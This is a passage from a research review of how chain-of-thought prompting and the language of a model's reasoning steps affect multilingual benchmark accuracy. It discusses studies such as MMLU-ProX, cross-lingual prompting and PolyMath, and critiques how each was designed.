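Translated tests avoid that problem but risk translation errors. For *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to translate 11,829 MMLU-Pro questions into 28 languages. Pairs of professional translators rated the accuracy of samples in 15 of those languages from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.06 in Yoruba to 4.90 in Korean, so mistranslation may explain a little more of the low scores in Yoruba. On the same Japanese sample, Claude's translations were rated more accurate than a native speaker's (4.60 versus 4.24), probably because the questions cover so many specialized fields.

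Xuan and colleagues compared zero-shot CoT with 5-shot CoT. Their results therefore show what exemplars add when the model writes steps in both cases, not what the steps add. The results for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off suggest that much of the benefit came from readable answers:

| Language | Zero-shot CoT | 5-shot CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.2% | 71.8% | +7.6 |
| Spanish | 69.5% | 68.7% | −0.8 |
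| Italian | 68.7% | 69.4% | +0.7 |
| German | 53.8% | 67.6% | +13.8 |
| French | 49.5% | 68.4% | +18.9 |
| Telugu | 29.0% | 51.0% | +22.0 |

Without exemplars, the model scored 20 points lower in French than in Spanish on the same questions. With five exemplars, the difference was 0.3 points. The model probably often failed to give its French answers in the expected form without exemplars, since it is very unlikely that it understood Spanish that much better than French or learned that much about the subjects from the French exemplars. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how many replies were unreadable. For Telugu, the exemplars may have helped with both the format and the reasoning.

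Scores far below chance point to the same problem. Even a model that didn't know the language should score about 10% on these questions by guessing. InternLM3-8B scored 28.9% in Serbian but 0.0% in Czech, even with exemplars. Scores this low must largely reflect missing or unreadable answers, although Xuan and colleagues describe the lowest scores, such as 0.6% in Wolof, as evidence of limited ability in those languages.

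Comparing a model's accuracy with reasoning mode on and off is a closer test of the effect of reasoning steps, although these prompts also asked for CoT. Turning it on raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 3.1 points in English and 19.3 in Telugu but lowered it by 6.9 in Yoruba. Without a count of unreadable replies, we can't tell whether reasoning itself helped more in Telugu than in English.

*Global MMLU* (2024) covers 42 languages but uses 5-shot prompts without a CoT comparison. It scored open-weight models by comparing the probabilities of the options, but had to read the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their replies. The paper cautions against comparing the two groups directly, partly for this reason.

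Reviewers edited 36.9% of the test's translated questions that they checked. A translation error can make a question harder by losing a detail. It can also make a question easier by leaving a name in English, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* notes. Peter and colleagues, who corrected MGSM, cite earlier work showing that machine translation distorted results on a Spanish version of MMLU. Such errors affect the CoT gain as well as accuracy, because reasoning cannot recover a number or condition that the translation left out.

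*Effectiveness of Zero-shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts* (2025) comes closest to the comparison this question needs. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on MMLU and a Japanese translation of part of it, with and without "Let's think step by step" at the end of the prompt. Both prompts were zero-shot, so exemplars can't explain the results. Adding the sentence generally lowered overall scores. With GPT-3.5, mathematics scores improved in Japanese, but improvements overall were weaker than in English. With GPT-4o mini, a few subjects improved in Japanese but none did in English.

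The English result for GPT-4o mini is hard to reconcile with Sprague and colleagues' tests, in which CoT nearly always helped on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The baseline replies may have included reasoning steps that the prompt didn't request. Counting the unreadable replies under each prompt would help explain the discrepancy.

### A test that would isolate the effect

A better test would use the same questions in every language and four kinds of prompt:

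| | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | A | B |
| Five exemplars | C | D |

*INCLUDE* compares direct answering with examples in the prompt to chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting without examples, so its results mix the effect of the examples with the effect of the reasoning steps. *MMLU-ProX* compares CoT prompting with and without examples, which measures the effect of the examples. The gain from CoT is the difference in score between CoT prompting and direct answering when both prompts include examples or neither does. Researchers could then compare these gains between languages, question by question.

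Researchers would need several hundred questions each in mathematics, science and the humanities, and bilingual experts would have to check all the translations in full. In A and C, researchers would have to confirm that the replies contained no reasoning steps in any language. In B and D, they could set the output limit separately for each language, high enough that almost no reply reached it.

Scoring should also treat both kinds of reply alike. One way is to add a translation of Kojima and colleagues' phrase "Therefore, the answer is" to the end of each reply and take the most probable next letter as the answer, so that every reply yields one.

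Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of the options. For these, a second model can read the reply and report the chosen letter, as GPT-4o mini did in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*. It was instructed not to answer the question itself, but it might still do so when a reply was unclear, so native speakers would need to check a sample. Researchers can also ask the question again when they can't extract an answer, as *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) did up to three times. This recovers some replies but gives prompts that produce more unreadable replies more chances to succeed, so researchers should report the share of unreadable first replies for each prompt and language.

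## In which language should the model write its steps?

Models usually answer non-English questions at least as well when they write their steps in English as when they use the question's language. The advantage of English is large for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, and small or absent for Spanish and Chinese. It may also be larger in science than in grade-school mathematics. The main exception is questions about local facts, where switching to English can lower accuracy.

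The early evidence came from mathematics. In MGSM's ten languages other than English, PaLM averaged 46.7% when it wrote its steps in the language of the problem, 50.1% when it wrote them in English, and 54.2% when the problem was first translated into English. GPT-3, which was weak in several of the languages, averaged 23.7%, 29.2% and 44.8%.

### English steps as a form of translation

English steps may help partly because they make the model translate. The best early evidence is on XCOPA, the test of causes and results, in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*. The researchers tested PaLM and Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, with the same four exemplars in both prompts. For CoT, they added short explanations in English. These are the results for eight of the 11 languages:

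| Language | PaLM, direct → English steps | Gain | Codex, direct → English steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 69.4 → 85.4 | +16.0 | 56.0 → 67.4 | +11.4 |
| Estonian | 77.4 → 91.0 | +13.6 | 73.8 → 88.8 | +15.0 |
| Haitian Creole | 78.0 → 89.6 | +11.6 | 55.6 → 79.6 | +24.0 |
| Quechua | 61.0 → 66.8 | +5.8 | 51.2 → 52.2 | +1.0 |
| Tamil | 85.4 → 90.8 | +5.4 | 54.6 → 55.8 | +1.2 |
| Chinese | 91.6 → 94.8 | +3.2 | 91.4 → 93.4 | +2.0 |
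| Indonesian | 92.6 → 94.0 | +1.4 | 88.8 → 91.4 | +2.6 |
| Italian | 96.0 → 97.4 | +1.4 | 95.4 → 96.6 | +1.2 |

The questions are translations of the same English test, so the causal reasoning is equally hard in every language. Yet PaLM gained 16.0 points in Swahili and 1.4 in Italian. A model has to restate a Swahili question in English to explain it in English, and the restating could help it more than the reasoning does.

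A ceiling effect explains part of the contrast, since PaLM already scored 96% in Italian and people score 97%. But it doesn't explain all of it, because English steps multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.6 in Swahili and 1.6 in Italian. Among low-resource languages, Codex gained least in Quechua and Tamil. Its direct answers in both were little better than guessing, which suggests it understood too little of the questions to translate them.

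The experiment had no native-language steps, so it can't show how much of the gain came from writing in English and how much from writing steps at all.

### Restating the question first

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-lingual Prompting*, turned the implicit translation into a separate stage. Their method needs no exemplars and works as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert in understanding the source language, gives it the question and adds "Let's understand the task in English step-by-step!"
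2. The model restates the question in English, usually piece by piece.
3. A second prompt tells the model to act as an expert in the task, such as arithmetic, and adds "Let's resolve the task you understand above step-by-step!"
4. The model solves the problem with its restatement still in the conversation, then gives the answer in a fixed format.

In one published example, an ordinary chain of thought left out the fact that Jessie is 20 years old and reached a wrong answer. Restating the question sentence by sentence kept that fact in the reasoning.

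The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on MGSM, in four of the languages and on average.

| Prompt | German | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 56.0% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 7.6% | 48.6% |
| Native-language steps | 70.0% | 54.0% | 26.4% | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| English steps | 73.6% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 22.0% | 57.8% |
| Translate-then-solve | 75.6% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
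| Cross-lingual prompting | 80.0% | 74.8% | 64.8% | 38.8% | 70.6% |

The model was free to write steps in the first row, so that row is not true direct answering, and comparing the other rows is more informative. Cross-lingual prompting did better than English steps in every language, and better than translate-then-solve in eight of ten, all but Bengali and Telugu. GPT-3.5 evidently read Telugu so poorly that a Google translation helped it far more than its own restatement did.

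Elsewhere, the method outperformed Google's translations, which suggests that its first stage does more than translate. Qin and colleagues examined 200 replies and found seven strategies in that stage, including starting on a solution, so the model gets extra room to reason as well as an English version of the question. Putting both prompts in a single message lowered average accuracy by 10.4%, and rewording the first prompt could shift the results by more than 4%.

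Qin and colleagues also had the model solve each problem in several languages and took the most common answer. This raised average accuracy to 76.7%, about 4.5% better than ordinary voting among several chains of thought. Adding high-resource languages to the vote helped, but adding low-resource languages lowered accuracy.

On XCOPA, cross-lingual prompting raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 80.6% with direct answering to 85.3%, compared with 83.5% for translation. The gain again depended on the language. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 73.4% in Tamil but fell from 95.2% to 92.8% in Italian. The researchers also report that cross-lingual prompting beat English steps by at least 6.8 points in three smaller models. With English steps, those models averaged 21% to 46% on a test where guessing scores 50%, so much of their improvement must have come from giving a readable answer more often.

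### Facts recorded in another language

A grade-school mathematics problem has the same solution in every language, but a model may have learned a fact about Korean history mainly from Korean text. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested whether English helps with such facts. They selected 1,060 Chinese, 1,345 Korean and 1,466 Arabic multiple-choice questions from existing tests, favoring factual ones. They asked each question in its original language, with and without the instruction "Think in English", and in an English translation from Google.

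| Model | Chinese: original / think in English / translated | Korean: original / think in English / translated | Arabic: original / think in English / translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5 / 59.0 / 54.5 | 63.6 / 62.7 / 60.3 | 61.6 / 60.8 / 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 / 63.7 / 59.1 | 65.5 / 65.1 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 70.3 / 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7 / 57.0 / 52.8 | 69.6 / 68.9 / 62.1 | 79.9 / 78.9 / 74.7 |
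| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7 / 70.2 / 61.2 | 78.1 / 75.2 / 67.6 | 83.8 / 82.4 / 77.5 |

"Think in English" lowered all 12 scores, but by only 1.1 points on average. Translation lowered ten of them, by about 3 to 10 points. The two exceptions were the Arabic scores of Mistral and Llama, which probably read Arabic less well than English.

Kang and Kim conclude that the gains from methods like cross-lingual prompting may not apply universally. But their experiment is a weak test of writing the steps in English, because they deliberately did not ask for step-by-step reasoning and the replies stayed largely in the language of the question. The small losses therefore show the effect of an instruction about language rather than the effect of a chain of thought written in English. The larger losses from translation are clearer, although Google may have mistranslated some names and cultural terms.

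The reverse experiment supports the idea that the language of the facts matters. When Kang and Kim gave the models the English translations and told them to think in the original language but answer in English, all 12 scores rose, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. These gains usually made up only a small part of the points lost to translation. Gemini gained most in Chinese, where it wrote nearly three-quarters of its replies in Chinese despite being told to answer in English.

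### Training a model to choose

If the best language depends on the question, a model might learn to choose it. In *AdaMCoT*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to make this choice. For each training question, the original model wrote one answer directly and others after reasoning in English, Chinese or Indonesian. GPT-4o converted the reasoning into final answers in the language of the question and scored every answer from 0 to 10. If the best answer scored at least 9, the researchers trained the model on it and any reasoning that led to it.

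They tested factual accuracy on a multilingual version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Llama improved in 31 of 32 languages, for example from 46.9% to 59.6% in Indonesian and from 50.1% to 59.1% in Chinese. In Hungarian, 214 wrong answers became right and 43 right answers became wrong. In Gujarati, the counts were 111 and 107. Qwen improved in 26 languages but lost 7.4 points in Vietnamese and 6.7 in Indonesian, even though Indonesian was one of its three thinking languages.

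The trained Llama most often chose English, and next most often answered directly. On an Indonesian question about Singapore's longest expressway, the original model named the wrong road, while the trained one reasoned in English and named the right one. When completing a *pantun*, a traditional verse form, reasoning in Indonesian gave lines that followed the form more closely.

These results don't show that choosing the language caused the gains. Training on selected answers could improve a model whatever language it reasons in, and the researchers did not report TruthfulQA results for a version that always reasoned in English. They did make that comparison on open-ended instructions:

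| Reasoning before the answer | English questions | Chinese questions | Indonesian questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.35 | 7.38 | 7.59 |
| Always in English | 8.35 | 7.71 | 7.86 |
| Always in Chinese | 6.99 | 7.38 | 7.23 |
| Always in Indonesian | 7.11 | 7.21 | 7.59 |
| Language chosen by the model | 8.35 | 8.13 | 8.13 |

English was the best fixed language for the steps, and letting the model choose the language scored even higher in Chinese and Indonesian. GPT-4o gave these scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, and had also selected the training answers, so the model may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o scores highly.

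Leaving the choice of language to a prompt works less well. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an earlier method that used only prompts to plan the reasoning languages lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score in 30 of 32 languages.

### The same knowledge questions in ten languages

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, compared prompts on *Global MMLU*, which has the same questions in every language. All the prompts were zero-shot and asked for reasoning, so the results don't measure the CoT gain. The four used here differ as follows:

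- **Native:** the instructions are in the language of the question and include "Think step by step before answering."
- **Native with a plan:** the instructions, also in that language, ask the model to outline a strategy and then apply it step by step. The paper calls this strategic CoT.
- **English instructions:** the question stays in its own language, but the instructions are in English.
- **Translate-then-solve:** the model itself translates the question into English, then reasons in English.

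| Language | Native | Native with a plan | English instructions | Translate-then-solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2% | 85.8% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| Spanish | 89.4% | 86.5% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| German | 88.2% | 84.3% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Hindi | 84.6% | 83.2% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| Indonesian | 88.0% | 82.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Bengali | 83.1% | 71.3% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Korean | 36.7% | 77.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
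| Sinhala | 75.3% | 71.0% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Swahili | 75.5% | 65.2% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Yoruba | 45.2% | 46.4% | 64.4% | 64.0% |

The paper attributes these scores to Llama 3.3 70B, but they are close to the scores it reports elsewhere for DeepSeek-V3.1 and far from those it reports elsewhere for Llama. If they are DeepSeek's, the model also reasoned before each reply, because the researchers had turned on its reasoning mode.

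Translate-then-solve added 7.4 points over the native prompt in Sinhala, 5.5 in Swahili and 18.8 in Yoruba. In Chinese, Spanish and German, it changed the score by less than a point. English instructions alone produced most of the benefit in Sinhala and Swahili and all of it in Yoruba, though Wu and colleagues credit translation. The English instructions may have led the model to reason in English, or it may have followed them better than the native ones, which came from Google Translate.

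It is also unclear why the prompt with a plan scored 11.8 points below the plain native prompt in Bengali and 10.3 below it in Swahili. Both prompts asked for steps, so the gap doesn't mean that steps hurt in those languages. Planning itself isn't harmful either, since an English version of the same prompt scored 87.1% in Bengali and 80.9% in Swahili. The longer translated instructions could have led to worse reasoning or to answers in an unexpected form.

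Korean is the strangest case because DeepSeek answered 86.6% of the Korean questions correctly with English instructions but only 36.7% with Korean instructions. Wu and colleagues suggest that Korean is severely underrepresented in the model's training, but the model scored about 75% in Sinhala and Swahili with native instructions. A more likely explanation, though only an inference, is that the scoring program missed many of the replies to the Korean instructions. If the model chose the right answer just as often with both prompts, about 58% of those replies would have to be unreadable to the program. DeepSeek's native Korean score was almost the same on the harder *MMLU-ProX* (35.7%), which fits a formatting problem better than a lack of Korean. The prompt with a plan may have scored 77.6% mainly because it worded the request for an answer differently. The paper doesn't report unreadable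 replies, so this explanation remains untested.

Translation can also hurt accuracy. On *MMLU-ProX*, with translation, Llama's accuracy fell by about 6 points in Chinese, Spanish, German and Indonesian, but rose from 18.8% to 36.2% in Yoruba. A weaker model may make mistakes while translating a long technical question that it could have understood in the original language.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek on XCOPA. Translate-then-solve raised accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8% in Swahili, from 95.8% to 96.8% in Indonesian and from 97.0% to 97.4% in Chinese. PaLM had also gained far more in Swahili than in the other two languages, but that experiment had no native-language prompt for comparison. The new results support the idea that part of PaLM's gain in Swahili came from switching to English.

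Choosing the better prompt for each question has so far added little accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a small program to compare the model's native and translated replies and pick one. It raised DeepSeek's average on *Global MMLU* from 81.7% with translation to 82.3%, but required running both prompts. At least one of the two replies was right on 88.3% of the questions, but that figure overstates how much a perfect choice would help, because two attempts give the model two chances to guess. Asking the model whether to translate produced lower accuracy than always translating.

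### Does science depend more on English than mathematics does?

Two studies found a larger advantage for English steps in science than in grade-school mathematics. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, tested six open-weight reasoning-trained models on MGSM and on GPQA Diamond, 198 questions from the GPQA science test. Such models tend to reason in English whatever the language of the question. To change this, the researchers gave an instruction and began the model's reasoning with a translation of "Ok, let me think step by step". Each model answered every question four times.

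The models were generally more accurate on both tests when they reasoned in English, and on MGSM the gap was wider for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. Reasoning in the language of the question lowered accuracy much more on GPQA. The drop there was smaller for Danish, the only high-resource language among the GPQA translations, than for the five Indian languages. When the models reasoned in English, their GPQA scores varied less across languages, so understanding the translated questions was probably not the main difficulty.

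The choice of languages can't easily explain the contrast, because Danish, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Telugu appeared in both tests. Difficulty might explain it, because GPQA is far harder than MGSM, and a model can solve a grade-school problem even if its reasoning is somewhat worse. GPQA also requires longer reasoning and scientific terms that are rare in Malayalam or Telugu text. A fairer test of subject would compare science with mathematics of similar difficulty.

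*DeepSEA* found a similar contrast in 12 Southeast Asian languages. It used MGSM and a science test with 735 biology, chemistry and physics questions in each language, taken from Indonesian school exams. English steps did as well as native-language steps or better on both tests. Their advantage was clearer in science and tended to be larger in low-resource languages. Gemma 3 12B and SEA-LION v4, a model built for the region, gained noticeably from English steps in science. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well on MGSM with either kind of step.

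In this comparison, the language of the instructions changed along with the language of the steps. The researchers used English instructions for English steps, but translated the whole prompt for native-language steps. Elsewhere in the paper, when English instructions asked Gemma 3 12B to reason in the language of the question, its mathematics score fell from 92.8% in English to 77.2% in the low-resource languages, while its science score fell only from 71.0% to 63.6%. If science depended more on the language of the steps, one might expect its score to fall further than the mathematics score. The translated instructions may therefore explain some of the advantage of English in science.

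Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model in the study, had little to gain from writing its steps in English. When instructed in English to reason in the language of the question, it scored 86.5% on science questions in English and 86.1% in the low-resource languages.

### The case for native-language steps

Users can check steps they can read. A student who asks for help in Hindi may want to follow the solution as well as see the answer, and a chain of thought in English is of little use if the student doesn't read English. A model can reason in English and then summarize its solution in Hindi, but the summary will repeat any misreading of the question.

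In an example from Saji and colleagues, Mike has three pen pals who each send him two five-page letters a week, and he sends each of them the same in return. At six minutes a page, he spends three hours a week writing. QwQ-32B solved the Hindi version when it reasoned in Hindi, but when it reasoned in English, it misread the number of letters as two in total and answered two hours. A Hindi speaker could easily spot that mistake if the steps were in Hindi.

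Where the difference in accuracy is a point or less, as in Spanish or German on *Global MMLU*, having steps in the reader's language may matter more than any accuracy gained by using English. In Yoruba, where English instructions added 19 points, writing the steps in Yoruba would greatly reduce accuracy unless better Yoruba instructions closed much of the gap.

Local knowledge is another reason to stay in the original language, but not for every question with cultural content. Wu and colleagues separated the questions in *Global MMLU* that depend on cultural knowledge from those that don't. On the cultural questions, translation did better than the native prompt in every language except Chinese. It raised accuracy from 72.6% to 78.8% in Swahili and from 78.8% to 83.3% in Bengali.

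This seems to contradict Kang and Kim's results, but the questions have different origins. The *Global MMLU* questions are translated from an English-language test with many questions about American law, history and politics, so English may be the best language for recalling the answers. Kang and Kim's questions came from tests written for Chinese, Korean and Arabic. A Swahili question about the US Constitution and a Korean question about a Korean festival both depend on culture, but a model's training data probably contains more about the Constitution in English and more about the festival in Korean.

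## Why do models reason less accurately in some languages?

On mathematics and science questions in low-resource languages, models lose accuracy mainly because they misunderstand the question. Giving a model a correct English translation restores most of the lost accuracy. On factual questions, a model often has the fact stored but retrieves it less reliably in some languages, and translating the question into English helps less consistently.

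### Four ways to get a wrong answer

A model can misunderstand the question, lack a fact or fail to retrieve it, make an error in its steps, or state a correct result wrongly. In a Korean word problem from *PolyMath*, a candle gets 2 centimeters shorter every hour, and the model must work out how much shorter it is after burning from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. (8 centimeters). In a factual question written in Hebrew, the model must give the year when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organization, was established (1992). That question comes from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi.

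| Failure | Candle problem | Kreeda Bharti | Can written steps repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Reads "every hour" as "every minute" and answers 480 | Doesn't recognize the name in Hebrew letters | Sometimes, if restating the question exposes the mistake |
| Missing or unretrieved fact | Unlikely, because the problem supplies almost everything | Never stored the year, or can't retrieve it from a Hebrew question | Often if the fact is stored, rarely if it isn't |
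| Error in the steps | Counts five hours instead of four and answers 10 | Recalls a false fact about the founding and infers the year from it | Often, because the model can do one part at a time and check it |
| Wrong expression | Works out 8 but leaves it out of the required box | Reaches 1992 but writes another year in the Hebrew reply | Rarely, because the error comes after the steps |

Most of these errors are hypothetical, but Qwen3-1.7B did misread the candle problem. It converted the four hours into 240 minutes and multiplied by 2. It then wrote that 480 centimeters seemed like a lot, reread the question, and got 480 again. Its arithmetic was right, so more careful calculation could not have helped.

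### Giving the model the right question

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* tried to measure how much each failure contributes. Because reasoning-trained models mostly reason in English, the paper divides their work into three stages: understanding the question, reasoning about it in English, and writing the final reply. These stages don't include a separate one for recalling facts.

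The researchers defined a language's gap as the model's accuracy in its best language minus its accuracy in that language. They then made two changes, separately and together:

- To remove misunderstandings, they began the model's reasoning with "I understand the question as", followed by the test's own English version.
- To remove errors in the final reply, they took the answer from the reasoning instead.

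For example, Qwen3-4B solved 29.3% of the easiest *PolyMath* problems in Swahili and 96.5% in English, a gap of 67.2 points. Taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply raised the Swahili score to 31.7%, adding the English version of each problem raised it to 88.0%, and doing both raised it to 90.1%. Adding the English version therefore raised the score by 58.7 points alone and by 58.4 points after the other change. The paper averages these two gains and attributes about 59 points, or 87% of the gap, to misunderstanding. The same calculation attributes about 2 points to the final reply, and the remaining 6 points count as reasoning failures.

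The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy without and with the English version.

| Language | *PolyMath*, low | *PolyMath*, medium | *PolyMath*, high | *MMLU-ProX-Lite* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 → 95.2 | 74.7 → 74.7 | 53.9 → 54.9 | 77.0 → 78.5 |
| Korean | 90.7 → 93.1 | 70.9 → 73.6 | 52.8 → 53.3 | 74.6 → 77.2 |
| Bengali | 83.2 → 94.4 | 64.8 → 68.5 | 44.8 → 49.1 | 74.6 → 78.2 |
| Telugu | 69.9 → 87.7 | 64.8 → 70.9 | 40.8 → 50.1 | 71.1 → 77.2 |
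| Swahili | 29.3 → 88.0 | 45.6 → 67.5 | 28.8 → 50.4 | 53.6 → 73.5 |
| Average of ten languages | 81.1 → 91.9 | 67.1 → 72.0 | 46.9 → 51.6 | 72.7 → 77.4 |

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed what they told the model about the question and measured the result. Three other wordings of the opening gave the same pattern. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.95 between how well a model translates a language into English and how well it reasons in that language. The correlation fits the explanation but is weaker evidence, since more training text in a language could improve both.

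Larger models misunderstood less often. On the easiest problems in Swahili, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 7.2% correctly without help, while the 14-billion-parameter model answered 73.3% correctly. The larger model reached 92.0% when given the English version.

The method probably overstates the role of misunderstanding somewhat. If a translated problem has lost a condition, the English version restores it, and the calculation counts the translator's mistake as the model's misunderstanding. Low-resource languages dominate the overall result because the paper gives more weight to languages with larger gaps. On the easiest problems, Swahili alone accounts for about 44% of the total gap across the nine languages other than English.

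The reasoning share is even less certain, because the researchers never measured it directly. In German, Qwen3-4B scored 8.5 points below English on the easiest problems, and giving it the English version of the questions recovered only about 2 of those points. The paper's method counts the rest as a reasoning failure. But the model had the English question and was reasoning in English, so it is hard to see why its reasoning would be worse. Faulty German questions and misread answers are other possible causes, since Peter and colleagues found both kinds of error in MGSM, the source of many of these problems.

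The *MMLU-ProX-Lite* results cover only mathematics, physics, chemistry, computer science and engineering, with 257 questions per language. The researchers chose these subjects to focus on reasoning instead of factual recall, so the results provide little evidence about why a model might fail a history question in Swahili.

### Translating only the misunderstood questions

A program that could detect misunderstandings could translate only the affected questions. The researchers tested several detectors on Qwen3-4B, counting a question as misunderstood if the model got it wrong without the English version but right with it. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of misunderstood questions a detector flags and the share of understood questions it does not flag.

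| Detector | *PolyMath*, low | *MMLU-ProX-Lite* |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on the model's internal state | 85.5% | 77.3% |
| The model's average confidence in its tokens | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini reading the reasoning | 71.7% | 55.6% |
| Random guesses based on each language's failure rate | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Asking the model whether it understood | 61.6% | 59.3% |

Models often wrote remarks such as "This is confusing" when they misread a question, yet asking them directly whether they had understood it worked poorly. The trained classifier detected misunderstandings best, but it may partly detect wrong answers in general, because all the "misunderstood" questions in its training data had wrong answers and all the "understood" ones had right answers. A question that a model got wrong on one run and right on the next by chance would also count as misunderstood.

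GPT-4.1 then translated the questions that the classifier flagged, and the model tried them again.

| Model and test | No translation | Flagged questions only | All questions | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, *PolyMath* low | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, *MMLU-ProX-Lite* | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.5% | 20.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, *PolyMath* low | 88.0% | 88.9% | 87.9% | 16.7% |
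| gpt-oss-20b, *MMLU-ProX-Lite* | 75.2% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 7.2% |

Selective translation worked very well for Qwen3-4B on easy mathematics, where the classifier flagged 86% of the Swahili questions and under 2% of the English ones. On the science test it achieved less than half the benefit of translating everything, and for gpt-oss-20b it achieved none. Using only the first 2,048 tokens of the reasoning, the classifier could choose questions well enough to raise Qwen3-4B's *PolyMath* average to 87.6%.

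### Exchanging reasoning between languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied the written reasoning of eight reasoning-trained models on MGSM and on MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 15 languages. To make a model reason in the language of the question, they either asked it to or wrote the opening of its reasoning in that language. The table shows accuracy on MMMLU for two models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, with the share of sentences in the requested language in parentheses.

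| Language | R1-Qwen-14B, asked | R1-Qwen-14B, opening supplied | R1-Llama-70B, asked | R1-Llama-70B, opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% (97%) | 72% (97%) | 84% (95%) | 86% (95%) |
| German | 66% (17%) | 60% (94%) | 78% (5%) | 76% (81%) |
| Bengali | 56% (2%) | 34% (94%) | 51% (1%) | 62% (91%) |
| Swahili | 32% (8%) | 27% (95%) | 63% (6%) | 62% (90%) |
| Yoruba | 31% (9%) | 23% (75%) | 40% (9%) | 36% (94%) |

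Both models largely ignored a simple request to reason in a low-resource language. When the researchers supplied the opening of its reasoning, R1-Qwen-14B wrote 75% of its sentences in Yoruba, and its accuracy fell to about chance.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to reason in the question's language often lowers accuracy. It did for R1-Qwen-14B in Bengali, but R1-Llama-70B gained 11 points in the same language. The opening supplied to force the reasoning language can also lower accuracy by itself. On MGSM, it lowered R1-Qwen-14B's accuracy from 84% to 76% in German, but also from 93% to 84% in English, where the model reasoned in English with or without it. The German loss is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons worse in German.

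In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers took R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning on an MGSM problem in one language, inserted it after the same problem in another language, and had the model answer immediately.

| Source of the reasoning | English question | Chinese question | Swahili question | Telugu question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| Chinese | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
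| Telugu | 41% | 40% | 37% | 38% |
| Swahili | 33% | 34% | 26% | 28% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on the language the inserted reasoning came from. When given Chinese reasoning, the model answered Telugu questions as well as Chinese ones, so it had little trouble giving a final answer in Telugu. The errors must have arisen before the final answer, but the experiment can't show whether the model misread the Telugu question or made mistakes in its reasoning steps, because the inserted reasoning contains both kinds of mistake.

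The language of the reasoning mattered less than its content. Translating Swahili reasoning into English with Google Translate raised accuracy on English questions only from 33% to 35%. The paper says that translating Swahili or Telugu reasoning usually helped, but translating Telugu reasoning lowered accuracy in 10 of the 11 question languages.

Errors in the final reply seem to lower accuracy in German. With English reasoning, the model answered 70% of the German questions correctly, 16 percentage points below its score on the English ones. Since the reasoning was the same, either the model must have given wrong final answers more often in German, or the scoring program missed more of its answers.

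### Do the answers depend on the steps?

Faulty reasoning steps can cause wrong answers only if the model uses them. To test whether models do, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the models' reasoning on MGSM. R1-Qwen-32B gave the altered number as its answer 12% of the time in English, 43% in German and 60% in Swahili. The Qwen3 models seldom copied the altered number, but removing the last third of their reasoning lowered their accuracy by 39 to 77 points, depending on the language.

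The answers therefore depend on the written text, and in some models they depend on it more outside English. The text still may not record everything the model computes. A model can also depend on the text without following the argument, for example by copying the last number it sees.

The study also measured agreement between languages. Of the MMMLU questions that R1-Qwen-32B got right in English or German, it got 78% right in both. For English and Swahili, it got 35% right in both. Low accuracy in Swahili explains much of the difference. The model got 78% of the questions right in English and 38% in Swahili, so the overlap would be about 34% even if the two sets of right answers were unrelated.

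The researchers attribute high agreement partly to similarity between languages. But when they excluded Swahili and Yoruba, agreement averaged 56.5% for pairs of Indo-European languages, only slightly higher than the 55.1% for pairs with only one Indo-European language.

### Prompting for checks and subgoals

Another explanation is that models check results, backtrack from mistakes, set subgoals and work backward from the goal less often when they reason outside English. Saji and colleagues compared how often QwQ-32B did these things in English and in the question's language. Such counts are correlational, so they can't establish that doing these things less often lowers accuracy. A model that has misread a problem may have less to check, and an easier problem may need less backtracking.

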